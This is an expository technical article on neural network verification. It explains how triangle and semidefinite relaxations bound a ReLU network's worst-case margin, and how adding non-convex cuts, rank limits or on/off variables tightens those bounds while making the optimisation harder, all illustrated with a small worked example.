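# Non-convex constraints in neural network verification: tighter bounds and harder optimisation problems

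## The verification problem and its convex relaxations

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. Interest grew after researchers found that accurate image classifiers can change their answer when an attacker changes the pixels imperceptibly. Testing can find such inputs, called adversarial examples, but a failed search proves little because a stronger attack may succeed later. Verification is also used outside image classification. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system on unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

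An exact proof requires finding the worst case over infinitely many inputs, which can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most verifiers therefore solve an easier, convex problem whose answer is a safe bound on the worst case. This bound is often too pessimistic to show whether the property holds. Adding non-convex constraints that every real computation of the network satisfies can tighten the bound, but may make the problem hard to solve again.

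### Networks, margins and the worst case

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the vector from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies the function ReLU(y) = max(0, y) to every entry. Each entry corresponds to one neuron. Its value y before the ReLU is called the pre-activation, and its value z = ReLU(y) afterwards is called the activation. The last layer usually omits the ReLU. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so a verifier treats them as constants.

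The allowed inputs usually form a box around a reference input, such as all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. The margin is the output quantity that must stay positive for the network to be safe. For a classifier, it is the score of the correct class minus the score of a wrong class, and the verifier repeats the calculation for each wrong class. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) states the problem as minimising the margin over all allowed inputs, subject to z = ReLU(y) at every neuron. The network is safe exactly when the minimum is positive.

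A very small network is enough to show most of what can go wrong. It has one input x in [−1, 1], two neurons z1 = ReLU(x) and z2 = ReLU(x − 1/2), and the margin

0.6 − z1 + 2·z2.

For x below 0, both neurons output zero and the margin is 0.6. Between 0 and 1/2, only z1 is active and the margin is 0.6 − x. Above 1/2, the margin is x − 0.4. The minimum margin is 0.1, at x = 1/2, so this network is safe.

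This case-by-case calculation is intractable for a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers instead solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose feasible set (the points that satisfy its constraints) contains every feasible point of the exact problem. Minimising over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so the relaxation gives a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound verifies the network, but a bound of zero or less is inconclusive because the point that attains it may not correspond to any computation the network can perform. The relaxation gap is the exact minimum minus the relaxation's minimum.

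A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if it settles every query, given enough time. A relaxation used alone is sound but generally incomplete.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU is linear on either side of zero. If the sign of each neuron's input were known, the network would reduce to linear equations, and solving a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints) would give the smallest margin in polynomial time. But if n neurons have inputs of unknown sign, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

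Katz and colleagues argued that a fast general method for verification is unlikely. They studied the search for a violation, which asks whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on both the inputs and the outputs. They showed that this search can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of three-part clauses. A clause whose parts q1, q2 and q3 take the values 0 or 1 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum of these expressions, which equals the number of clauses only when all of them hold. The search is thus NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Verification asks for the opposite answer, that no violation exists, and for this reason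 *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes computing exact robustness as coNP-hard.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) found two flaws in the original proof, though the result stands. The proof put no limit on the size of the numbers in a violating input, and its method for forcing continuous inputs towards 0 or 1 did not work as intended. The paper repairs both parts and shows that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output. The difficulty lies in determining the side of zero on which each neuron lies. A list of these sides is enough evidence of a violation, because a linear program can then check that a matching violating input exists. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed bound.

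### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the pre-activation y of a neuron lies between known bounds l and u for all allowed inputs. If l ≥ 0, then z = y; if u ≤ 0, then z = 0. Neither case costs any accuracy. The neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u, and then its graph consists of two line segments that meet at a kink. This graph is not convex: a convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the segment from one end of the graph to the other runs above the kink. The smallest convex set that contains the graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which three inequalities describe:

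z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

Ruediger Ehlers proposed this approximation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Replacing every unstable ReLU with a triangle turns verification into a linear program. Its accuracy depends on l and u, which the verifier must compute first, by interval arithmetic or by solving smaller problems of the same kind. Wide bounds make large triangles, and looseness in early layers widens the bounds in later ones. Many fast verifiers also replace the two lower edges with a single line z ≥ αy, with α between 0 and 1, which lets them bound the margin by substituting one layer into the next. According to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), state-of-the-art verifiers still rely on linear relaxations of this type and recover completeness by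 splitting the problem into cases.

In the running example the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper edge of its triangle is z1 ≤ (x + 1)/2. Minimising the margin pushes z1 up to this edge and pushes z2 down to its true value, ReLU(x − 1/2). For a given x the lowest margin is then

0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + 2·ReLU(x − 1/2),

which falls until x = 1/2 and rises afterwards. At x = 1/2 the linear program can take z1 = 3/4, where the real network gives 1/2, and the bound comes out at 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. The relaxation gap is 0.25, and a safe network goes unverified.

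### The convex relaxation barrier

In the late 2010s, much research went into tighter and faster linear bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) placed the existing methods in one framework, in which a verifier encloses each activation function in a convex set, and identified the tightest relaxation this framework allows. For ReLU, it is the triangle relaxation with the tightest pre-activation bounds that the framework can supply. Some verifiers of the time worked instead with the dual problem, attaching a multiplier to each constraint and searching for the multipliers that gave the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the dual of the original non-convex problem gives the same bound as the tightest relaxation.

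They then measured how much this ceiling mattered. Most earlier methods had only approximated the optimum. Computing it required solving linear programs for the bounds of every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years in total. One test network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, was adversarially trained (on attacked images) and tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1. A gradient-based attack showed that its error under perturbation was at least 15.86%. The best triangle relaxation could only guarantee that the error was at most 61.59%, a modest improvement on the 71.34% from a fast approximate method. An exact solver with an hour per problem lowered this bound to 34.37%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network was provably robust but the best linear relaxation failed to show it.

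The gap was much smaller for networks trained specifically to have tight linear bounds. For one of these, at the same ε, the exact error was 14.45% and the triangle relaxation guaranteed an error of at most 17.24%. The barrier is therefore a serious limit mainly for networks trained without verification in mind. On one such network, an adversarially trained model in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2023), methods based on the linear relaxation certified an accuracy of at most 20.9%, while attacks suggested that the true figure could be as high as 77.4%.

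Despite its name, the "convex relaxation barrier" theorem covers only methods that enclose each ReLU separately, as a function of the single number y. Other convex relaxations soon produced tighter bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but takes the convex hull (the smallest enclosing convex set) over all the separate inputs to the neuron's weighted sum. That hull may need exponentially many inequalities, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time, so a solver adds them only as needed. In the running example, the bounds do not improve, because each neuron has one input and the hull is again the triangle.

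Other methods enclose several neurons jointly. In the running example, the convex hull of all true triples (x, z1, z2) would give the exact answer of 0.1, because a linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull. But Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest relaxation for an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem. Practical methods therefore work on small groups of neurons. Even this takes a lot of time, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes computing joint bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons.

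Mao and colleagues proved that treating a layer's neurons jointly does not remove the problem, even with unlimited resources for each layer. In their example, the first layer has two activations, u1 and u2, which can reach every nonnegative point with u1 + u2 ≤ 1 and the points on either axis out to 2. The later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is never below 1 over the reachable points. The point (1, 1) is not reachable, but it lies midway between the reachable points (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex description of the layer must include it, and the value there is 0. The same obstruction remains when a relaxation handles any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly, and Mao and colleagues call it a universal convex barrier. The verifier can still be exact if it divides the input set into suitable pieces or rewrites the network with extra neurons.

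### The semidefinite relaxation

A different convex relaxation, older than the barrier result and outside its scope, comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The number z equals ReLU(y) if and only if

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 or z = y, and the inequalities force z to be the larger of the two. Interval bounds can also be written as quadratic constraints, since l ≤ x ≤ u holds exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu. The verification problem now has only linear and quadratic constraints, but it is as hard as before.

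The next step is lifting. Let x be the vector of all inputs and activations, and let X be a symmetric matrix of new variables whose entries stand for the products of two entries of x. The constraint z(z − y) = 0 then requires the entry for z² to equal the entry for zy. (If y is a weighted sum plus a bias, the entry for zy is the same weighted sum of entries of X, plus the bias times z.) Each quadratic constraint becomes linear in x and X, and the only remaining non-convex constraint is X = xxᵀ.

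That requirement amounts to two matrix inequalities. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Then X = xxᵀ holds exactly when

X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0 and xxᵀ − X ⪰ 0.

The semidefinite relaxation (SDP) keeps the convex inequality X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0. In any direction v, this inequality gives vᵀXv ≥ (vᵀx)², which describes the region on and above a parabola. The SDP drops the opposite inequality, which describes the non-convex region on and below the parabola. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2020) identifies this omission as the source of the relaxation gap. Adding the dropped inequality back in full would restore the original NP-hard problem.

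The same step has a description in terms of rank. Border X with x and the number 1 to form the matrix

P = [1, xᵀ; x, X],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The kept inequality holds exactly when P ⪰ 0. If P also has rank one, then X = xxᵀ and the problem is exact, so the basic SDP is what remains after one deletes the rank condition.

For the running example, write X(a, b) for the entry that stands for the product ab. The basic SDP minimises 0.6 − z1 + 2·z2 subject to P ⪰ 0 and

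- z1 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ x, X(z1, z1) = X(x, z1);
- z2 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ x − 1/2, X(z2, z2) = X(x, z2) − z2/2;
- X(x, x) ≤ 1, from −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

### Vectors in place of numbers

Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric interpretation of the SDP that shows its looseness. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a table of dot products between some set of vectors. Since P is positive semidefinite, the SDP assigns a vector to each number in the network and a unit vector e to the constant 1. The value of a variable is the component of its vector along e. Products of variables become dot products of their vectors, so X(x, x) is the squared length of the vector of x.

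In these terms the ReLU equation z(z − y) = 0 says that the vector of z is perpendicular to the vector of z minus the vector of y. By the theorem about the angle in a semicircle, the vector of z then ends on a sphere that has the vector of y as a diameter. The centre of this sphere has component y/2 along e, and its radius is half the length of the vector of y. The highest value that z can take is therefore

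z ≤ (y + length of the vector of y)/2.

In an actual network computation, all the vectors lie along e. The vector for y then has length |y|, so the right-hand side is (y + |y|)/2, which equals ReLU(y). But the SDP does not require the vectors to lie along e. If the vector for y tilts away from e while its component along e stays equal to y, it gets longer, and z can exceed ReLU(y) by up to half the extra length.

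This happens in the running example. The constraint X(x, x) ≤ 1 lets the vector of x have length 1 whatever the value of x, so z1 can rise to (x + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle, and the lowest possible bound is again −0.15. The SDP attains this bound. With e = (1, 0), the vector of x can be (1/2, √3/2), which has length 1 and gives x = 1/2. If the vector of z1 is (3/4, √3/4) and the vector of z2 is zero, all the constraints hold, z1 = 3/4, z2 = 0, and the margin is −0.15. Adding interval bounds for the activations, as Ueda and colleagues do in their version of the SDP, does not help here because the bound 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 becomes X(z1, z1) ≤ z1, which this solution satisfies with 3/4 on both sides.

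The two relaxations tie partly because the interval [−1, 1] is symmetric about zero. For one ReLU with general bounds l and u on its input y, the SDP allows the output z to be as large as (y + √((l + u)y − lu))/2. This curve has the same endpoints as the top edge of the triangle but lies above it in between, unless l = −u. For a neuron in isolation, the triangle is therefore at least as tight as the SDP, as Raghunathan and colleagues also observe.

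The SDP's advantage appears when neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues consider z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [−1, 1], and minimise −z1 − z2. The true minimum is −2. The triangle relaxation gives −3 because it treats each neuron as if its pre-activation had a vector of length 2. In the SDP, the two pre-activation vectors cannot both be that long, because their squared lengths add up to twice the total squared length of the two input vectors, which is at most 4 here. The SDP bound is therefore −(1 + √2) (about −2.41).

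The SDP bound's advantage over the triangle bound grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a layer of m neurons with d inputs in [−1, 1] and random weights of +1 or −1, where the margin is minus the sum of the activations. They proved that the triangle bound is at most −md/2, while the SDP bound is, with high probability, at least −c(m√d + d√m) for some positive constant c.

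Their experiments support this. They tested three networks on 1,000 random MNIST images at ε = 0.1 and counted the images that each method failed to certify. The attack column gives the share of images on which a gradient-based attack produced an error, which is a lower bound for the other two columns.

| Training of the network | Attack succeeds | SDP fails to certify | Linear program fails to certify |
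|---|---|---|---|
| To keep gradients small | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| To tighten the linear bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The last row probably overstates the SDP's advantage a little. That network has several hidden layers, and both methods used crude interval bounds for them. Tighter bounds might have improved the linear program's result somewhat. The SDP also relied on interval bounds, and failed on more than 90% of images without them. It took around 25 minutes per image, compared with 5 for the linear program.

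Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the SDP is exact if and only if every optimal solution has all of its vectors collinear with e. He proved that, under mild conditions, the SDP is exact for one hidden layer when the problem is modified to seek the smallest input change that brings the output within a set distance of a target. The relaxation is usually loose with several hidden layers, and often loose in practice for a linear margin. It is loose for the running example, which has one hidden layer and a linear margin.

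Raghunathan and colleagues conclude from the geometry that constraints that keep the vectors short tighten the bound. In the SDP solution above, X(x, x) equals 1 although x² is only 1/4. Adding the constraint X(x, x) ≤ x² would force the vector of x to lie along e, so z1 could not exceed ReLU(x) and the bound would rise from −0.15 to the exact 0.1. Every true computation satisfies this inequality, but it is non-convex and belongs to the half of X = xxᵀ that the SDP omits.

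## What a valid non-convex constraint is and when it tightens the bound

Adding the constraint X(x, x) ≤ x² closes the gap in the running example. The constraint is valid because every true computation satisfies it, and it raises the bound because every optimal solution of the SDP violates it. Its non-convexity affects only how hard the new problem is to solve, not whether the constraint is valid or tightens the bound.

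### Valid constraints and cuts

A constraint is valid if every true computation of the network on an allowed input satisfies it. A cut is a valid constraint that a verifier adds to a relaxation to remove points that no true computation produces. A cut is convex if the set of points that satisfy it, ignoring the relaxation's other constraints, is convex. Otherwise it is non-convex. Ma and Sojoudi use the term "non-convex cut" for any valid constraint that is not convex.

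Take the first neuron of the running example, z1 = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and suppose that a crude relaxation keeps only 0 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 and z1 ≥ x. It then allows x = −1 with z1 = 1, although the network gives z1 = 0. Either of these cuts removes that point:

- z1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, the upper edge of the triangle. This cut is convex because it is a linear inequality.
- z1(z1 − x) ≤ 0, half of the ReLU equation. This cut is non-convex, because the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) satisfy it while their midpoint (0, 1/2) makes the left-hand side 1/4.

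The convex cut leaves the whole triangle feasible, whereas the non-convex cut, together with z1 ≥ 0 and z1 ≥ x, leaves only the graph of the ReLU.

Whether a constraint is convex depends on the variables used to write it. After lifting, the second cut becomes X(z1, z1) ≤ X(x, z1), which is linear and already in the SDP. The non-convexity is now in the equation X = xxᵀ.

### When the bound rises

Let S be the set of true computations, R the feasible set of the relaxation and C the set of points that satisfy the new constraint. If the constraint is valid, then S ⊆ R ∩ C ⊆ R. A minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower, so

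min over R ≤ min over R ∩ C ≤ min over S.

The new bound is therefore at least as high as the old one and never exceeds the exact minimum. *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* (Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio, 2023) states this result for the non-convex constraints it adds to an SDP. The result applies to the global minimum over R ∩ C. If this set is non-convex and a solver stops at a local minimum, the value it reports may be above the exact minimum and therefore not a valid lower bound.

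The bound rises strictly if and only if every optimal point of the relaxation violates the constraint. If one optimal point survives, it still attains the old minimum. If none survives, every remaining point has a larger margin, and so does the best of them. (This last step needs a best point to exist, which it does when the feasible set is closed and bounded.)

Removing the solution that a solver happens to return may not be enough. In the SDP solution described earlier for the running example, the vector of z2 is zero. Consider two valid constraints, each a product of quantities that are never negative in the network:

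z1(z2 − x + 1/2) ≥ 0 and (z1 − x)z2 ≥ 0.

Both constraints become linear after lifting. The first removes that solution, where the product is −3/8. But the SDP has another optimal solution, with the same vectors for x and z1 and (0, √3/2) for z2. It satisfies the first constraint but violates the second. Either constraint alone therefore leaves the bound at −0.15. Every optimal solution violates at least one of them, so adding both raises the bound.

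Ma and Sojoudi state that a cut that removes the current solution strictly raises the bound if either of two conditions holds. The first is meant to ensure that the current solution is the only optimal point, in which case the result follows from the rule above. The second is that the cut comes from a non-convex constraint enforced without approximation, but this is not enough when several points are optimal. Suppose the margin in the running example were z1. The exact minimum is 0 and the SDP attains it, but some of the SDP's optimal solutions have z1 = 0 and X(z1, z1) = 1/4. The constraint X(z1, z1) ≤ z1² removes these solutions, but the bound stays at 0 because it was already exact.

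The two product constraints above also show that convex cuts can tighten an SDP. Ma and Sojoudi concluded instead that convex cuts of this type only add computing time, because they multiplied z − y ≥ 0 by itself and proved that the result, (z − y)² ≥ 0, already follows from P ⪰ 0. Their proof does not cover products that involve two different neurons. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) tested a relaxation that requires all such products to be nonnegative, on 100 random networks with ten hidden neurons each. Without that requirement, the bounds were typically useless, with relative errors between 243 and 51,000.

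### A case with nothing to gain

Sometimes no valid constraint can tighten the bound. One example is minimising a linear function of y and z for a single unstable neuron z = ReLU(y), with y between l and u. The minimum over the triangle occurs at a corner, and all three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), are values the neuron can actually take, so the triangle bound is exact. More generally, a linear function has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Burer and Saxena, 2009) uses this fact to organise its survey of quadratic problems.

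For example, suppose y lies in [−1, 1] and we minimise y/2 − z over the triangle. Every point on the upper edge is optimal, with value −1/2. The non-convex cut z(z − y) ≤ 0 removes all of that edge except its two ends, which are still optimal, so the bound stays at −1/2.

Whether a non-convex constraint tightens the bound can depend on the starting relaxation. If y lies in [−1, 3] and the objective is 3y/4 − z, the exact minimum is −3/4, but the SDP gives −7/8 because it allows points above the triangle when the interval is asymmetric. A non-convex cut would close this gap, but so would the triangle's upper edge, which is linear and takes much less computation to add. Lan and colleagues therefore start from an SDP that already includes the triangle inequalities, so any gain from their non-convex constraints is beyond what those inequalities achieve.

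With more than one neuron, the triangles together can allow points outside the convex hull of the true computations. In the running example, the linear program's solution is x = 1/2, z1 = 3/4 and z2 = 0. Averaging the true computations at x = −1 and x = 1, with weights 1/4 and 3/4, gives the same x and z1 but gives z2 = 3/8. Separate averages of true computations can match each neuron's values, but no single average matches both neurons' values.

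Convexifying each non-convex constraint separately therefore achieves little. *Convex Relaxations of Non-Convex Mixed Integer Quadratically Constrained Programs* (Saxena, Bonami and Lee, 2008) gives the example of variables restricted to 0 or 1. The convex hull of these restrictions alone is a cube, which hardly helps to solve the problem. The gain comes from combining the restrictions with the constraints that link the variables.

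### The missing half of X = xxᵀ

The SDP's gap comes from the half of X = xxᵀ that it drops, X − xxᵀ ⪯ 0. Ma and Sojoudi restore this half one direction at a time. For a vector φ with one entry per variable, every true computation satisfies φᵀXφ = (φᵀx)². Saxena and colleagues had earlier split this equation into two inequalities:

(φᵀx)² ≤ φᵀXφ and φᵀXφ ≤ (φᵀx)².

The first is convex, and the SDP already requires it for every direction φ. Solvers that cannot handle a matrix inequality directly can add the constraint for selected directions. *Chvátal-Gomory Rounding of Eigenvector Inequalities for QCQPs* (2026) uses the name eigen-cuts for a linear version of these convex cuts.

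The second inequality, T ≤ t² with t = φᵀx and T = φᵀXφ, is the non-convex cut. It is non-convex because the points (t, T) = (−1, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy it but their midpoint (0, 1) does not.

A finite number of these cuts restores the exact problem. Let M = X − xxᵀ. The SDP ensures that M is positive semidefinite, so φᵀMφ ≥ 0. The cut then forces φᵀMφ = 0, which implies Mφ = 0 because M is positive semidefinite. If the cut holds for n linearly independent directions, where n is the number of variables, then M = 0 and X = xxᵀ. Saxena and colleagues proved a stronger result for bounded problems. If one imposes the cuts for any n mutually orthogonal directions in sequence and replaces the feasible set by its convex hull after each step, the final set is the convex hull of the exact feasible set.

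When only a few cuts are added, the choice of direction matters. A given SDP solution violates the cut for a unit direction φ by φᵀMφ, which is largest when φ is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. Both papers choose directions from eigenvectors in this way, although Ma and Sojoudi print the matrix with its sign reversed. A convex solver cannot accept the cut directly, so both papers approximate it by dividing the range of φᵀx into pieces.

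In the running example, the direction of x alone is enough. The SDP already requires X(x, x) ≥ x², so the cut X(x, x) ≤ x² makes the two equal and puts the vector of x along e. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Because the vector of x is x times e, its dot product with the vector of z1 is x times z1. Hence X(x, z1) = x·z1.
2. The ReLU constraint of the SDP gives X(z1, z1) = X(x, z1) = x·z1, while P ⪰ 0 gives X(z1, z1) ≥ z1². Hence z1² ≤ x·z1.
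3. If z1 > 0, dividing by z1 gives z1 ≤ x. Otherwise z1 = 0. In both cases z1 ≤ ReLU(x).

The linear constraints already ensure that z2 ≥ ReLU(x − 1/2). The margin is therefore at least 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 1/2), which is the network's true margin at x, so the bound rises from −0.15 to the exact value, 0.1.

At the SDP solution described earlier, the leading eigenvector points along 2x + z1, and the cut in that direction also raises the bound to 0.1. The cut X(z2, z2) ≤ z2² does not raise the bound, because the vector of z2 in that solution is zero and already satisfies it.

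### What the cuts do to the vectors

Zhang calls the SDP tight only if it has a unique solution and that solution has rank one, which means all the vectors are collinear with e. He requires uniqueness because the usual solvers, interior-point methods, converge to an optimal solution of maximum rank, and so would usually miss a rank-one solution if others existed. For verification, only the bound has to be exact. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, use this weaker meaning of tight, which requires only that some optimal solution has collinear vectors. Such a solution corresponds to an actual computation by the network, so no valid constraint can remove it or raise the bound.

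A φ-cut requires the sum of the variables' vectors, weighted by the entries of φ, to be collinear with e. The squared length of this sum is φᵀXφ, and its component along e is φᵀx. The cut requires φᵀXφ ≤ (φᵀx)², which is possible only if the sum has no part perpendicular to e. If φ has one nonzero entry, that variable's vector must itself lie along e, but if φ has several, the perpendicular parts of the weighted vectors only have to cancel.

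The earlier example with two inputs, z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), shows the difference. The SDP gives a bound of about −2.41, while the exact value is −2. A cut in the direction x1 + x2 raises the bound to −√5, about −2.24. The vectors of x1 and x2 still tilt away from e in opposite directions, so the tilt cancels in their sum but remains in their difference. Adding a second cut in the direction x1 − x2 aligns both vectors with e and gives the exact value.

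Two cuts suffice here although there are four variables. In any ReLU network, one cut per input can close the entire gap, however many neurons follow. Once all the input vectors lie along e, so do the pre-activation vectors of the first layer. The three steps above then give each neuron its true output and put its vector along e as well, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Zhang uses this induction to recognise exact solutions. A single cut was enough in the running example because it has only one input, but an image classifier has hundreds or thousands.

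Ma and Sojoudi explain the effect through the angles between pairs of vectors. They argue that a cut moves some pairs that point in nearly the same direction closer to e, and that such pairs tend to end up on opposite sides of it. Part of the argument is heuristic, since it assumes well-conditioned weight matrices and holds for many pairs, not all. They also prove that reducing the possible angle between a vector and e lowers an upper limit on the gap for at least one variable. Lowering that limit does not guarantee a better bound on the margin, because the bound improves only if every optimal solution violates the cut.

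How much a non-convex constraint can tighten the bound depends on the network and the verification problem. Zhang's modified problem seeks the smallest input change that brings the output within a distance ρ of a target. For a single neuron with target 1 and starting input x̂, the SDP relaxation of this problem is loose only if x̂ ≤ 0 and 1/(1 + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < 1. Zhang reports that, in tests on a convolutional network, the relaxation was tight in 100% of cases with one layer and in none with two or more. Azuma and colleagues derive conditions under which a related SDP is exact for single-neuron and single-layer networks. Where these conditions hold, a non-convex cut would add computation without improving accuracy.

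Zhang illustrates the effect of depth with the network ReLU(ReLU(x)), which computes the same function as ReLU(x). With one layer, the hidden vector must lie in a ball around the target, and the shortest vector in this ball points along e. With two layers, the first hidden vector only has to lie within a hyperboloid, where a vector tilted away from e can be almost as short as one along e. This tilt allows the SDP to reach a lower value.

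### Rank limits, complementarity and on/off variables

Another way to impose the missing non-convexity is to limit the rank of P. This limit is non-convex because averaging two matrices can increase the rank. For example, [1, 1; 1, 1] and [1, −1; −1, 1] both have rank one, but their average is the identity matrix, which has rank two. Chiu and Zhang define a family of relaxations in which P has rank at most r. The bound never rises as r grows, and it goes from the exact minimum at r = 1 to the ordinary SDP bound at r = n + 1, where n is the total number of inputs and activations. Intermediate limits also reduce the number of variables, which is their main practical use.

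One can also add the complementarity condition z(z − y) = 0 to the triangle relaxation without lifting it. Together they describe the ReLU exactly, so imposing the condition at every neuron restores the exact problem. Brown and colleagues write the condition with two nonnegative variables, z and z − y, whose product must be zero.

On/off variables express the same choice. Give each unstable neuron a variable a that equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not, and require

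z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ y, so z = y. If a = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the inequalities gives back the triangle. Therefore, when every unstable neuron has such a variable, restricting these variables to 0 or 1 removes the entire gap of the triangle relaxation. In the running example, the linear program's solution corresponds to a = 3/4 for the first neuron. Complete verifiers enforce the restriction by branching on the two values.

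On/off variables also fit the quadratic form used for the SDP. Burer and Saxena note that a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 satisfies a² = a, which lifts to the linear equation X(a, a) = a. The non-convex part is X(a, a) ≤ a², a φ-cut in the direction of a.

The table gives the bound for the running example when a verifier adds each constraint alone.

| Constraint added | Starting relaxation | Bound |
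|---|---|---|
| None | SDP or triangle | −0.15 |
| Rank of P at most 2 | SDP | −0.15 |
| Rank of P at most 1 | SDP | 0.1 |
| Complementarity, or a 0/1 variable, for z1 only | Triangle | 0.1 |
| Complementarity, or a 0/1 variable, for z2 only | Triangle | −0.15 |

A rank limit of 2 does not tighten the bound because the SDP already has an optimal solution of rank 2. Constraining z2 does not tighten the bound either, because the triangle relaxation's optimal point already gives that neuron its true value.

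Brown and colleagues attribute the SDP's gap to cancellation. Any positive semidefinite P is a sum of matrices of the form ppᵀ, and a constraint can hold for the sum while failing for the separate terms. In the running example, the SDP solution is the sum of two such terms, with p = (1, 1/2, 3/4, 0) and p = (0, √3/2, √3/4, 0), where the entries correspond to 1, x, z1 and z2. The product z1(z1 − x) is 3/16 in the first term and −3/16 in the second, so the total is zero and the SDP's constraint holds.

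The cancellation becomes impossible if P contains entries for both z and z − y and every vector p in the sum has only nonnegative entries. A matrix with such a decomposition is called completely positive. Brown and colleagues proved that requiring P to be completely positive, together with linear and squared versions of the network's equations, gives the exact minimum. The set of completely positive matrices is convex, so an exact formulation can be convex. But testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, as Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) point out in *(DNN)^2*. They compare this formulation, where all the difficulty is in the matrix condition, with the one that uses on/off variables, where it is in the search over cases.

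## Why the tightened problem is hard to solve

In the running example, the margin has only three linear pieces, so its minimum is easy to find once a cut has closed the gap. In larger networks, non-convex cuts cause several difficulties. The worst-case running time grows exponentially. Solvers that are fast in practice return a value above the minimum, which cannot serve as a lower bound. Lagrangian duality, the usual way to get lower bounds, cancels the effect of the cut. A convex reformulation can be just as hard to solve.

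### How few cuts make the problem hard

Adding one φ-cut per input makes the SDP exact for any ReLU network, so solving the SDP with all of these cuts is as hard as verification. Unless P = NP, no method can solve it exactly for every network in polynomial time.

Fewer cuts might seem to leave an easier problem. Park and Boyd (2017), in *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, list one encouraging case: minimising a quadratic function f0 subject to a single quadratic constraint f1(x) ≤ 0 takes polynomial time even if neither function is convex. The best-known instance is the trust-region problem, which minimises an arbitrary quadratic function over a ball. The method looks for a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and the largest number α such that

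f0(x) + λf1(x) ≥ α for every x.

At any allowed x, the second term is zero or negative, so f0(x) ≥ α and α is a lower bound on the minimum. The S-lemma guarantees that the largest such α equals the exact minimum if some point satisfies f1(x) < 0.

For example, the minimum of x − x² subject to x² ≤ 1 is −2, at x = −1. With λ = 3/2, the sum x − x² + (3/2)(x² − 1) equals (x + 1)²/2 − 2, which is never below −2, so the bound is exact.

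The guarantee can fail when there is a second constraint. If x must also be at least −1/2, the minimum rises to −3/4, but the best bound from multipliers is −3/2. This problem is still easy because it has only one variable, but problems with many variables and many linear constraints are hard in general. Pardalos and Vavasis (1991), in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard*, proved that minimising a quadratic function under linear constraints is NP-hard even if the function curves downwards in just one direction. Earlier work had shown that the problem is NP-hard if the function curves downwards in every direction and solvable in polynomial time if it does so in none. The trust-region problem stays easy however many directions curve downwards, so the difficulty also depends on the other constraints, and a network relaxation has many of those.

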